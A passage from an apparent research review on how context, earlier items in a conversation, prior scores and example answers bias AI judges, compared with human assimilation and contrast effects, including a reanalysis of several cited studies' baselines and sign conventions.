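All these theories can explain why a moderate context attracts a judgment and an extreme one repels it. An extreme example may seem not to belong with the target, may prompt a search for differences, or may be so noticeable that people correct for it. Brewer and Chapman (2003), in *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards*, note that comparison with a standard and set/reset both use categories to predict when contrast will occur, but largely leave out whether the context is relevant enough to have any effect. They add that the 1997 version of selective accessibility emphasised relevance but dealt with assimilation.

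Experiments can also separate the theories by having people judge a second target. If the context changed the standard, it should affect that target too, whereas subtraction should affect only the first. Experimenters can also tell people something false about the bias. If people hear that Hawaii makes the Midwest look better, the flexible correction model predicts that they will lower their rating of the Midwest, even though Hawaii really made it look worse. Changing whether people look for similarities or differences tests selective accessibility most directly. It is less decisive against inclusion/exclusion, because looking for similarities may also make people more likely to group the context with the target.

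Several of the studies had a baseline, but not all of them used it to find the direction of the shifts.

| Study | Baseline | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted weights | The same people without an anchor, always first | Direction for each anchor, apart from practice |
| Scandal and trust | Students who got the scandal question last | Direction for each rating |
| Wine and lobster | No grouping question, but the same products | Direction for each grouping, not for the products |
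| Brandenburg Gate | A group without an anchor, used to choose the anchors | Only the high-low gap, from the published scores |
| Olympic gymnastics and diving | None | Only whether neighbouring scores rise and fall together |

The two studies with the clearest baselines, on weights and on the scandal, are very small. Joustra and colleagues mention that a large replication project reproduced the results of only 36 of 100 psychology studies. The safest conclusion is that the direction of a context effect can change with distance and category, but the exact turning points and sizes are much less certain.

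### Predictions for an AI judge

An AI judge could show the same patterns for different reasons, or not show them at all. The human research is still useful for choosing what to vary, and it suggests four predictions about the scores. Suppose an AI judge prices a handmade mug photographed next to a vase.

**Distance.** A vase worth a little more than the mug should raise the mug's price, and a vase worth far more should lower it. To test this, an experimenter could have the judge price many vases separately and then put each one next to the mug. The baseline would be the mug's price next to a vase of equal value. Let x be the logarithm of the vase's price divided by the mug's baseline price, and let s be the shift in the logarithm of the mug's price. A simple curve that first rises and then reverses is

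s = αx − βx³,

with α and β both positive. The shift is largest at x = √(α/(3β)) and returns to zero at x = √(α/β).

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, a vase worth three times as much as the mug raises the mug's price by about 17%. A vase worth about 7.4 times as much has no effect, and one worth 20 times as much lowers the price by about 53%. Three experimenters who each tested only one of these vases would report assimilation, no effect and contrast, respectively. If the judge moved its price part of the way toward the vase's, the shift would keep growing as the vase's price rose. Vases worth less than the mug need a separate test, because their effect may not mirror that of more expensive ones. Adding a constant and an x² term to the curve would allow for this asymmetry.

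**Ambiguity.** A blurred photograph of the mug should leave more room for assimilation than a sharp one with the maker's name and a recent sale price. Each version needs its own baseline without the vase, since the extra details may themselves change the mug's estimated price. Contrast need not shrink in the same way, because a mug of known value can still look cheap next to a fine vase. Less assimilation with a clearer target wouldn't show that the judge works like a person, because any system that treats the surroundings as evidence should rely on them less when it has more information about the mug.

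**Category.** The experimenter can copy the wine study. The photograph shows the mug with a porcelain vase and a plastic bucket, and before pricing the mug, the judge answers one of two questions. "Which objects are ceramic?" groups the mug with the vase, while "Which objects have a handle?" groups it with the bucket. If grouping works as it did for the wine, the mug's price should be higher after the first question. The price after a neutral question, such as how many objects there are, shows whether one grouping raised the price or the other lowered it. Comparing that neutral price with the price from a photograph of the mug alone, after a similar neutral question, shows the combined effect of the vase and bucket.

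Telling the judge to ignore the vase could leave some assimilation, remove it or turn it into contrast. The experimenter also has to give this instruction with the neutral photograph, a comparison missing from Lee's necklace study. Suppose the judge prices the mug at $20 in the neutral photograph and $26 next to an expensive vase, and the instruction alone raises the neutral price to $22. With the instruction, a price of $24 next to the vase would mean inflation had fallen from 30% to about 9%. A price of $18 would be an overcorrection, about 18% below the new baseline.

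A vase that doesn't change the judge's price for the mug gives the clearest test of correction, because there is nothing to correct. If telling the judge to ignore the vase lowers the price below that for the neutral photograph with the same instruction, the judge is behaving as if the vase had inflated the price. The experimenter could then tell the judge that such vases usually make mugs look cheaper. If the correction depends on what the judge has read about the bias, the price should now rise.

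## Earlier items in the same conversation

Running an AI judge costs less when many items share one conversation, because the model doesn't have to reprocess the instructions for each one. The earlier items and their verdicts then become context for the next item, although nobody chose them for their effect on it. Several studies have tested whether this context moves the next verdict toward the earlier ones or away from them, and one large study appears to describe its own result backwards.

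### Threshold priming in people and models

Researchers who test search engines first met this problem in the people they ask to rate how relevant each document is to a query. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2013 study by Falk Scholer and colleagues, in which people who first saw documents of low relevance rated later ones more highly than people who first saw moderately or highly relevant ones. This is called *threshold priming* because the early documents seem to set a threshold that later ones must meet. It is a contrast effect, and it fits the idea from inclusion/exclusion theory that people use an excluded item as a standard of comparison. If moderately relevant documents are a fair neutral context, the comparison with the moderate group suggests that the low-relevance documents inflated the later ratings.

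Chen and colleagues tested language models in a similar way. They used ten queries from a public collection in which human assessors had rated passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact answer). A model rated a whole batch of passages at once. Each batch opened with four or eight passages that the assessors had rated 3 in one version and 0 in the other, and ended with four or eight target passages they had rated 2. Each query had 20 trials, and both versions of a trial used the same targets. The table averages the published results over the ten queries. "4 + 4" means four opening passages and four targets.

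| Model | Batch | After 3s (H) | After 0s (L) | H − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 + 4 | 1.37 | 1.86 | −0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 + 8 | 1.30 | 1.86 | −0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4 + 4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | −0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 8 + 8 | 1.29 | 2.06 | −0.77 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 4 + 4 | 1.68 | 2.07 | −0.39 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 8 + 8 | 1.97 | 2.10 | −0.13 |
| LLaMa2-70B | 4 + 4 | 1.65 | 2.04 | −0.39 |
| LLaMa2-70B | 8 + 8 | 1.75 | 1.70 | +0.05 |

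Most models rated the targets lower after good passages than after poor ones. LLaMa2-70B did so only in the shortest batches. With four opening passages and eight targets it showed no clear difference, and with eight of each the difference reversed, but was barely significant (p = 0.049). That average difference was small, but queries varied widely, with five showing significantly higher ratings after the good passages and two showing significantly lower ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reversal may resemble anchoring, which other researchers have found in human assessors, but they didn't test this.

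The study has no neutral batch, so the contrast can't be split into inflation and deflation, and the human rating of 2 can't serve as the baseline. In the longest batches, GPT-4o gave the targets 2.06 after poor passages and 1.29 after good ones, which looks like pure deflation if its baseline was 2. But in the shortest batches it gave 1.67 and 1.08, so the same baseline would mean that both contexts deflated the ratings. On one query, about the definition of "lps laws", it gave 0.54 and 0.16, so its ratings of those passages were evidently lower than the assessors' whatever came first. To find the baseline, the experimenters could have had each model rate the targets alone, or after other passages rated 2.

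In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce threshold priming by giving the judge a personality. They prompted three models to imitate someone high or low on one of five traits, such as openness or neuroticism. They measured priming as the absolute difference between the average ratings after good and after poor passages, and compared it with and without a personality in eight combinations of batch length and target relevance. High agreeableness reduced the difference in all eight with both Llama 3 models and in none with GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism reduced it in six of eight with every model.

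As with the necklace's formal-to-yard ratio, a smaller gap doesn't mean the judgments are closer to the baseline. An agreeable judge might shrink the gap by rating everything near the top of the scale. Because the gap is an absolute value, a switch from 0.6 points of contrast to 0.5 points of assimilation would also count as a success. Chen and colleagues say they did not examine accuracy.

### Twelve models with and without a history

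Temkit's *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments") has the missing baseline, since it also tests each item in a fresh conversation. Twelve models judged 63 items, answering one of three questions about each: whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. A third of the items were meant to be clearly good, a third borderline and a third clearly bad. The models judged each item either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges, in which the answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. With ten runs per condition, the experiment took 84,088 calls.

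"Yes" is the favourable answer to all three questions, so any shift toward "yes" is inflation. A mostly-"yes" history is a high context, and a mostly-"no" history is a low one. The histories were scripted with correct answers, so a mostly-"no" history contained mostly bad items as well as mostly negative verdicts, and this design can't separate their effects.

Temkit reports a small overall effect of −0.17 standard deviations. Verdicts flipped in 15.3% of cells, where a cell is one model judging one item after a history of one kind and length. Five earlier exchanges had as much effect as fifty, but the experiment can't show what happens with fewer than five.

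The effect was larger when the model was unsure. Temkit measured this by the entropy of its answers in fresh conversations,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of "yes" answers. H is 0 if all ten answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. The effect was −0.36 standard deviations for the items with the highest entropy and −0.15 for those on which all the answers agreed. A model's uncertainty also did not match the labels well, because in 79% of the cells with a borderline item the model had given the same answer every time.

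The correlation of 0.47 between entropy and the absolute size of the shift overstates the link with uncertainty, because some of it comes from chance variation. If a model answers "yes" half the time in every condition, two sets of ten answers will still differ by about 18 percentage points on average, while a model that always gives the same answer will show no difference. The comparison of signed effects doesn't have this problem, because chance differences in opposite directions tend to cancel.

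Temkit also concludes that negative history shifts scores more than positive history. The ratio of the two average shifts is about 2.1. Comparing the absolute shifts for the same model and item gives 1.52, which Temkit prefers because it doesn't depend on which items are in each group. Both ratios, like the 15.3%, ignore the sign of the shift, so they can't show whether a negative history made judges harsher or more lenient.

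### Toward the history, or toward "yes"

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the direction. Its formula for the *bias score* is

BS = P(r\* | history) − P(r\* | fresh conversation),

where r\* is the answer whose share the score follows. For a mostly-"yes" history, r\* is "yes". For a mostly-"no" history it is "no", and for a balanced one it is also "no". A positive score therefore means that the judge moved toward the history's majority answer, or toward "no" if the history was balanced.

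The average scores were −0.113 after mostly-"no" histories, +0.053 after mostly-"yes" histories and −0.101 after balanced ones. By the formula, the first score means that "no" became 11.3 percentage points less common. The abstract and most of the main text describe both negative scores as shifts toward "no", which would be correct if the score always measured the change in the share of "yes". The table gives the change in that share under each reading.

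| Comparison | By the formula | By the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" against fresh | +11.3 points | −11.3 points |
| Balanced against fresh | +10.1 points | −10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" against fresh | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |
| Mostly "no" against balanced | +1.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Mostly "yes" against balanced | −4.8 points | +15.4 points |

According to the formula, all three histories inflated the verdicts, mostly through an effect of about 10 points from having any history present. The content of the history had a weak contrast effect, making approvals slightly more common after many rejections and less common after many approvals. According to the main text, however, the two one-sided histories shifted verdicts in their own direction, and a balanced history made judges harsher.

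An appendix contains evidence that favours the formula. It lists five borderline comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected ten times out of ten in fresh conversations but approved ten times out of ten after ten mostly-"no" exchanges. Each scored −1.00, which the appendix explains as a shift away from the history. These cases are extreme, but they show how the calculation worked in practice.

The second comes from a separate test that recorded the probability of "Yes" as the first word of the answer. For GPT-4.1 Nano judging code, this probability averaged 0.13 in a fresh conversation. Mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories both raised it, whether they had 5 exchanges or 50. The formula implies this result, which rules out the main text's account for that model and task.

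The third comes from a temperature test. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. At two lower settings, the same model's average score on code after mostly-"no" histories was −0.281. If that were a change in the share of "yes", the share would have had to fall by 28 points from about 13%, which is impossible. Lowering the temperature also changes the starting share, because the model picks its likelier answer more often. But with two possible answers, this can at most double the average share of "yes", to 26%, which is still too low for a 28-point fall.

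One remark in the paper fits the main text better. Temkit replaced an early version of the program that extracts the verdicts because it tended to miss "yes" answers. According to the paper, this overstated the share of "no" in fresh conversations and so hid part of the effect. That makes sense if histories push judges toward "no", but if they push toward "yes", the mistake would have exaggerated the effect. The correction may also have changed even more verdicts in the conversations with a history, so the remark is weaker evidence than the examples and the probabilities.

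About 7% of responses contained no clear verdict, and the share was higher in fresh conversations (9.7%) than after a balanced history (7.0%). These missing answers could account for a 10-point shift only if nearly all of them would have gone the same way.

The formula is therefore probably right about the direction, and the abstract is probably wrong. The summary in Temkit's public code repository also describes the result as "assimilation, not contrast". The main data file there stores the condition and the extracted verdict for every response, so counting the "yes" answers in each condition would settle the direction for all twelve models.

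### What changes if the formula is right

History raises the probability of "yes" by an average of 8.9 points. The abstract instead describes the effect as a move of about five points in the probability of "no", but that figure averages three scores that follow different answers under the formula. The positive score therefore partly cancels the two negative ones, even though all three represent a shift toward "yes".

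The claim about negative history also changes. A mostly-"no" history has about twice the effect of a mostly-"yes" one, but it makes the judge more lenient. Under either reading, the claim depends on the baseline, because the mostly-"yes" history has the larger effect when compared with a balanced history, whether that is −4.8 or +15.4 points.

The 4.8-point drop after mostly-"yes" histories is probably real, but the 1.2-point rise after mostly-"no" histories may be chance. Each of these content effects has a standard error of about 1.5 points for these twelve models, according to a rough calculation that allows for the repeated use of the same 63 items. The paper doesn't directly test the drop, because its statistical model compares scores that follow different answers.

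For borderline items, that model's estimates imply that "yes" became 20.7 points more common after a mostly-"no" history, 16.1 points after a balanced one and 3.9 points after a mostly-"yes" one. The contrast between histories is clearer for these items than in the overall averages. For clearly bad items, the estimated shifts after balanced and mostly-"yes" histories are close to zero. A history seems to make judges accept more borderline items without making them accept clearly bad ones.

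Temkit also describes two regimes. The average score was positive when the history's majority answer matched the answer an item deserved, which the paper calls assimilation, and −0.116 when it didn't, which the paper calls contrast. A general shift toward "yes" can produce both results. Borderline items count as deserving a "yes", so about two-thirds of the items do. About two-thirds of the matching cells therefore have a mostly-"yes" history, where a rise in "yes" gives a positive score, while about two-thirds of the other cells have a mostly-"no" history, where the same rise gives a negative score. The paper explains the second regime by saying that the model simply stays near its original answer, but a model that kept its original answer would score zero, not −0.116.

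The formula gives a gap of 5.3 − 11.3 = −6 points between the two one-sided histories, which agrees with threshold priming. A study without a fresh baseline would therefore also have found contrast, but it would have missed the larger effect, that both histories inflated the verdicts.

It is less clear whether the judges became more lenient or merely said "yes" more often. Temkit ran a test that could separate these, asking two models "Should this code be rejected?" so that "yes" became the unfavourable answer. "Yes" should then become less common if a history makes the judge lenient, and more common if it favours the word itself. But the paper reports only the ratio between the absolute effects of the two one-sided histories. With the reversed question, this ratio fell from 1.41 to 1.12 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 1.11 to 0.98 for Llama 3.2 3B. With 21 items per model, the two histories' effects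 did not differ significantly under either wording. The signed changes in the share of "yes" from the same runs would be more useful, because they would show whether "yes" became more or less common.

### Unrelated conversation and earlier verdicts

A balanced history contains earlier evaluations, so its effect might come from having any conversation at all or from having made judgments before. Temkit separated the two with a filler history that contained no evaluations. GPT-4.1 Nano scored −0.05 after the filler and −0.30 after a balanced history of verdicts. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.18 and −0.45. By the same formula, these figures are increases in "yes":

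| Model | Filler against fresh | Balanced verdicts against filler | Balanced verdicts against fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +5 points | +25 points | +30 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18 points | +27 points | +45 points |

Unrelated conversation accounts for about a sixth of the increase in GPT-4.1 Nano and two-fifths in Llama. The rest comes from something specific to the earlier evaluations. If the main text's reading is correct, the proportions would be the same, but all the shifts would be toward "no". Both models are small and had some of the largest effects in the main experiment, so the proportions may not hold for stronger judges.

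The earlier evaluations may have shown the models what counts as acceptable. In a fresh conversation, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "Yes" an average probability of only 0.13 on the code items, although a third of them were meant to be clearly good. A balanced history shows the model several pieces of code that passed, and even a mostly-"no" history usually includes one or two. Learning from these examples would explain why every history raised approvals. It wouldn't explain why mostly-"no" histories raised them at least as much as balanced ones, but contrast might.

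The filler test also casts doubt on Temkit's conclusion that any five one-sided exchanges are enough to shift the scores, wherever they occur. The same two models judged code after 50 exchanges, of which 45 were balanced and 5 were mostly "no". The average score was −0.36 when the five came at the start, −0.39 when they came at the end and −0.38 when they were spread throughout. But this experiment had no fully balanced history for comparison, and in the filler test such histories gave the two models an average score of about −0.38. The position of the five exchanges may not have mattered because they had no effect beyond that of the other 45.

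The same reasoning applies to the finding that 50 exchanges had no more effect than 5. Temkit suggests that models quickly detect a one-sided pattern and that further examples add nothing. But if most of the effect comes from the presence of earlier evaluations, the model doesn't need to detect a pattern. Testing histories of one, two and three exchanges would show how quickly the shift appears, and testing balanced histories of the same lengths would show how much of it depends on the verdicts.

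### What fresh conversations and balanced batches can remove

Temkit mainly recommends judging each item in a fresh conversation, especially when the decision is important. This removes both the presence effect and the content effect, whether they inflate or deflate scores, because there is no history to cause them. It costs more and doesn't remove baseline error. The experiment measured how far verdicts moved, not whether they became more accurate, so some of the inflation may have been an improvement.

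When separate conversations are too expensive, Temkit recommends shuffling the items so that likely passes and likely fails are mixed. This can reduce the content effect by preventing long runs of similar verdicts, but it can't remove the presence effect, because a balanced history still contains verdicts. "Yes" verdicts rose by 11.3 points after mostly-"no" histories, and by the formula they would still rise by about 10 after a balanced one. They rose by only 5.3 points after mostly-"yes" histories, so replacing one of those with a balanced history would move the verdicts further from the fresh baseline.

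Temkit tested the advice by having three models judge all 21 items on a topic in one conversation, with their own earlier answers as the history. In the sorted version, the good items came first, then the borderline ones, then the bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth position. Temkit attributes this rise to the growing history in its main text, but notes in an appendix that a judge unaffected by history would also say "no" more often as the items got worse. In the mixed version, there was no significant drift with position.

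Scores can be biased even when they don't drift. In the recommended mixed order, scores averaged 0.116 lower than in fresh conversations. In the sorted order they averaged only 0.015 lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sorted order isn't necessarily better, because opposite shifts in good and bad items can average out to near zero. But the mixed order kept a sizeable shift throughout the batch, as one would expect if mixing removes only the content effect.

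Temkit warns users of mixed batches to expect a drift toward "no", so a user might lower the bar for approval to compensate. But if the batch score follows the share of "no", as the score for balanced histories does, the judge is already more lenient than in its fresh verdicts, and lowering the bar would add to the error.

Another suggestion is to use fresh conversations only for items on which the model is unsure. Each of these items is affected more than the others, but together they make up a small part of the total. The model gave the same answer every time in about 88% of the cells that Temkit sorted by uncertainty, and those verdicts shifted too. Finding the unsure items also requires judging every item in a fresh conversation at least once, which removes some of the saving.

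Temkit also advises tracking the running ratio of acceptances to rejections. This can reveal a verdict rate that changes during a session, but not a shift that is complete after five exchanges and then stays constant. To detect that kind of shift, the operator would need the ratio from fresh conversations, which they could estimate by judging a random sample of the batch again, one item per conversation. With 200 items and about 15% of verdicts differing between the two settings, the standard error of the shift would be about 2.7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a 10-point shift and its direction, but not to measure a content effect of one or two points.

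## Prior scores, other opinions and warnings about consequences

Judging each item in a fresh conversation removes the influence of earlier items, but the prompt may still contain an earlier judgment of the same item. This can happen when an AI revises its work until a judge accepts it and the software keeps the score of each failed version in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a score changes the next one. Most judges gave lower scores when the prompt included a prior score. But all the prior scores were low, so the main experiment can't show whether the judges moved toward the prior score or were harsher on revised work.

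### Prior scores below the pass mark

Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of "competent but not exceptional" quality, including summaries, stories and factual answers. Eight models scored them from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.0, using three prompts. The neutral prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. Each model scored each text 100 times per prompt at each of four temperatures, and 185,271 of the 192,000 calls produced a usable score.

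The table compares the full version with the neutral prompt.

| Model | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 points |
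| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight models show deflation, though it is very small in two of them. The last two changes in acceptance could be due to chance. Acceptance falls more when more scores lie just above 4.0, which may be why it fell further for Gemma than for DeepSeek-R1, even though Gemma's scores shifted only about a quarter as much.

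The prior scores averaged about 2, and the researchers had screened the texts to score about 3 to 5, so nearly every prior score was below the neutral baseline. This is a *one-sided design*, in which all the contexts fall on the same side of the baseline. It can establish deflation because it includes a neutral condition, which a high-low comparison lacks. But it can't separate assimilation to a low number from a general severity toward revised work, because both predict lower scores.

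### Two tests that separate the explanations

Write N for the neutral score and a for the prior score. If a judge moves a fraction α of the way toward the prior score, and also takes k points off any revised text, the shift is

s = α(a − N) − k.

Pure assimilation means k is zero, and pure severity means α is zero. A judge might also be severe only toward work that has already failed, and every text in the experiment had already failed. The table shows invented shifts for a text with a neutral score of 4.

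| Explanation | Prior 1 | Prior 2 | Prior 3 | Prior 4 | Prior 5 | Average for priors 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation (α = 0.2) | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Severity toward revised work (k = 0.4) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Severity toward failed work | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

An experimenter who used only priors of 1, 2 and 3 and reported the average shift would get −0.4 in all three cases. In a *dose-response test*, the experimenter checks whether the score rises with the prior score. Among failing priors, this happens only under assimilation. The experimenter can also include high prior scores. A prior of 5 would raise the score above the baseline only under assimilation. Passing priors also distinguish severity toward all revised work from severity toward failed work alone. If assimilation and general severity are both present,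 the slope gives α, and the shift at a prior score equal to N gives −k.

Testing whether high prior scores raise a judge's scores requires texts with neutral scores low enough to rise. Sixty of Kapetanovic and colleagues' model-text pairs had neutral scores between 3.0 and 4.5. The prior-score record lowered the score in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227. The deflation therefore isn't just a result of scores starting at the top of the scale. But the prior scores for these texts were also all failing, so the results don't show how high prior scores would affect the judge.

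The main experiment drew prior scores at random from a continuous range, so its data could be used to test every model for a dose-response effect. Regressing each model's scores on the prior scores, with the text and attempt number held fixed, would show how much the model's scores change as the prior score rises. The paper instead reports these slopes from smaller experiments with a few models and texts.

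### The revision label and the first digit

The revision-only prompt tests whether the word "revision" is enough to lower a score. In one of the smaller experiments, GPT-4.1 gave a piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with the neutral prompt, 4.80 with the revision label and 4.36 with the full record. The label alone accounts for about 31% of the fall. The full record adds both the attempt number and the prior score, so either might be responsible for the rest. A fourth attempt suggests that a text has failed three times, which could make a judge harsher even without a prior score. A prompt with the attempt number but no score would separate the two effects. So would the control that Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest, a matched prompt with an irrelevant number.

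They also recorded the probability of each possible first digit of the score. With the neutral prompt, "5" had a probability of 0.926 and "4" had 0.074. With the full record, "4" had a probability of 1.000. That probability hardly changed as the prior score rose from 1.0 to 3.9, with a slope of 0.0002 per point. They describe the pattern as threshold-like, meaning that the effect depends on whether the record is present rather than on the size of the prior score.

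The digit test can't establish this, because GPT-4.1 gave decimal scores. A slope of 0.2 would have raised its scores from about 4.1 to 4.6 as the prior score increased, and these all begin with 4. The revision label alone may also have caused the switch from 5 to 4, since 4.8 begins with 4 too. The same test on three Llama models adds little, because Llama-3.2-3B's score fell by 0.12 but didn't clearly vary with the prior score, and the other two models' scores barely changed.

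### Step-by-step reasoning and a warning

A separate experiment on a summary about relativity did measure the slope of the score itself, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Only the prior score varied, between 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, while the attempt number stayed at 2. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a plain prompt, one that required step-by-step analysis of each criterion, and one that warned the model to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision labels. They also ran each prompt without the record, so each has its own baseline.

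The last two columns follow from the reported averages and slopes, assuming a straight line.

| Prompt | Neutral score | Average with a prior score | Shift | Slope per point | Shift at prior 1.0 | Shift at prior 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 | −0.82 | −0.05 |
| Step-by-step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 | −1.38 | +0.09 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 | −0.45 | −0.47 |

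With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1's score clearly rose with the prior score. A prior of 1.0 lowered it by about 0.8 points, while a prior of 3.9 barely changed it. If that trend continued, a prior equal to the neutral score would cause a shift close to zero, as pure assimilation predicts. This result comes from only one text and four prior scores, but it is better evidence than the first digits, and it contradicts the idea that only the presence of the record matters.

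Step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled the slope and increased the average deflation by about half. Perhaps the model used the extra steps to find faults that fit the low score, as selective accessibility would predict for a person, but the experiment doesn't test this. At a prior of 3.9, the line puts the score slightly above the neutral one, which suggests the true relationship is curved.

The warning also failed. It made GPT-4.1's scores independent of the prior score but left them nearly half a point too low. The model now behaved like a judge that is severe toward any revised or failed work, rather than one that assimilates its scores to earlier ones. According to the fitted lines, the warning roughly halved the error after a prior score of 1.0 but created a large error after a prior score of 3.9, so someone who tested it only with very low prior scores would conclude that it helped.

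The separate baselines matter because the warning raised the neutral score from 4.245 to 4.500. Comparing the warned score of 4.043 with the plain baseline would give a shift of only −0.20 and make the warning look quite successful. The anchoring index for a single anchor would also be misleading, at about 0.13 for a prior score of 1.0 and 0.78 for a prior score of 3.9, even though the warned scores were almost the same.

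### Wrong labels in message screening

Kapetanovic and colleagues at the messaging company Infobip also tested GPT-4.1 on real messages that people had classed as compliant, drifting or prohibited. For 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly, the prompt presented one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, as the earlier verdict. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and agreement with the wrong label rose by 7.3 points.

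This is much stronger evidence of assimilation than the lower scores. If the record had only made GPT-4.1 more careless, the new errors should have been split between the two wrong labels. Greater severity doesn't explain the errors either. None of these messages were compliant and 100 were prohibited, so if "drifting" is the middle category, about three-quarters of the wrong labels were more lenient than the correct one. A stricter judge would have chosen most of them less often.

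The warning worked better here, with no estimated loss of accuracy (95% interval −5.0 to +4.6 points) and almost no increase in agreement with the wrong label. That fits its effect on the scores, where it stopped the number from shifting them but did not remove the general severity. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy to 68.0% even without an earlier label, and to 62.6% with one.

A second set contained 222 messages that the older classifier had got wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them with the neutral prompt, 23.0% with the revision label and 11.3% when it saw the original wrong label. The word "revision" seems to have had no effect by itself here. With the warning, the correction rate still fell, from 29.7% to 22.5%, so the warning does not reliably fix the problem even for labels.

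### Supplied scores on both sides of the baseline

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, gave AI judges both high and low prior scores. Three models reviewed 98 health research papers and scored them from 1 to 4, with or without a score that had supposedly come from a specialised model. Their instructions were to treat this score as a starting point and depart from it only on substantial evidence. A judge that moves toward the score is following instructions, so these results can show whether judges move up as well as down toward a given score, but not how they respond to a score they should ignore.

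In the main setting, Llama-3.1-8B saw each paper with each of the four possible scores. Higher supplied scores tended to produce higher final scores, with a correlation of 0.32. The final score matched the supplied one 31.9% of the time, which Preiss and Yang cite to show that the model didn't simply copy. A judge that ignored the supplied score and always gave a paper the same mark would match it in one of the four cases, or 25%, so the supplied score had a real but modest influence on this model.

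Neither figure uses the neutral score, but another comparison by Preiss and Yang does. They gave the model the human experts' scores and looked at the papers on which it had originally disagreed with the experts. Of 68 neutral scores below the experts' scores, 31 rose to match, and of 82 above them, 38 fell to match. Both proportions are 46%, so higher supplied scores seem to have inflated judgments about as often as lower ones deflated them.

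Some of these changes would have happened anyway. In another 144 cases the neutral score already equalled the supplied one, yet 51 of those scores changed. Assimilation can't explain those changes, because the two scores already matched. The results for the larger Llama-3.1-405B are more convincing, since it corrected 76 of 106 mismatches and changed only 16 of 188 matches, although the paper doesn't split this model's corrections by direction.

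A judge's own scores can also act as prior scores. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 scored four qualities of a summary in one reply, and it tended to give higher scores after a score above 5 out of 10 than after a lower one. A good summary may deserve several high scores, so the researchers also changed the order of the qualities and found that the coherence score depended on the judgments before it. They would need GPT-4 to score coherence alone to learn whether high earlier scores raised the coherence score or low ones lowered it.

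### An example answer with a score attached

Prompts often include an example answer to show the judge what a given score means. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that when the researchers were testing a financial assistant, adding one example of a 4-point response changed the scores of unrelated responses. They then had five models score about 4,800 responses from 1 to 5, with an example answer to the same question labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The neutral prompt had no example.

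When given an example labelled from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give scores close to the label. Their scores moved with the label, so this looks like assimilation rather than a general effect of having an example. A label of 5 distorted the spread of scores much less. DeepSeek-V3 already gave more than half of the responses a 5 without an example, so its scores had little room to rise.

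The direction for individual responses is less clear. The paper measures stability by the share of scores that changed and the average size of the change, neither of which shows direction. When GPT-4o was given a 5-point example, 45.5% of its scores changed on one benchmark, and the average size of the change across all responses was 0.56 points, so the average signed change could be anywhere from −0.56 to +0.56. A perfect example might raise scores by assimilation or make an ordinary response look worse by comparison. Signed differences from the neutral scores would show the direction.

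The researchers had models write an answer poor enough to match each lower score, so the example's text changed along with its label. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the writing quality. Attaching different labels to the same example would isolate the number's effect. The examples also contained useful information, and those labelled 5 brought the judges' scores closest to human ones, so some of the shifts were improvements.

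Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, compared the effects of giving a judge good and bad scored examples from other questions. The judge scored four responses to each question, and the correct response got the highest score in 71.7% of cases without an example, 72.4% with a good one and 73.8% with a bad one. These figures don't show whether the examples inflated or deflated scores, because raising or lowering all four scores equally would leave the winner unchanged.

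### Other agents' opinions

Opinions from other AI agents are harder to study because they can change the answer as well as its rating. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, an agent answered a question, saw six statements attributed to named people, and answered again. The statements were all correct, all wrong or evenly mixed. In a control condition, the agent answered again without seeing any statements.

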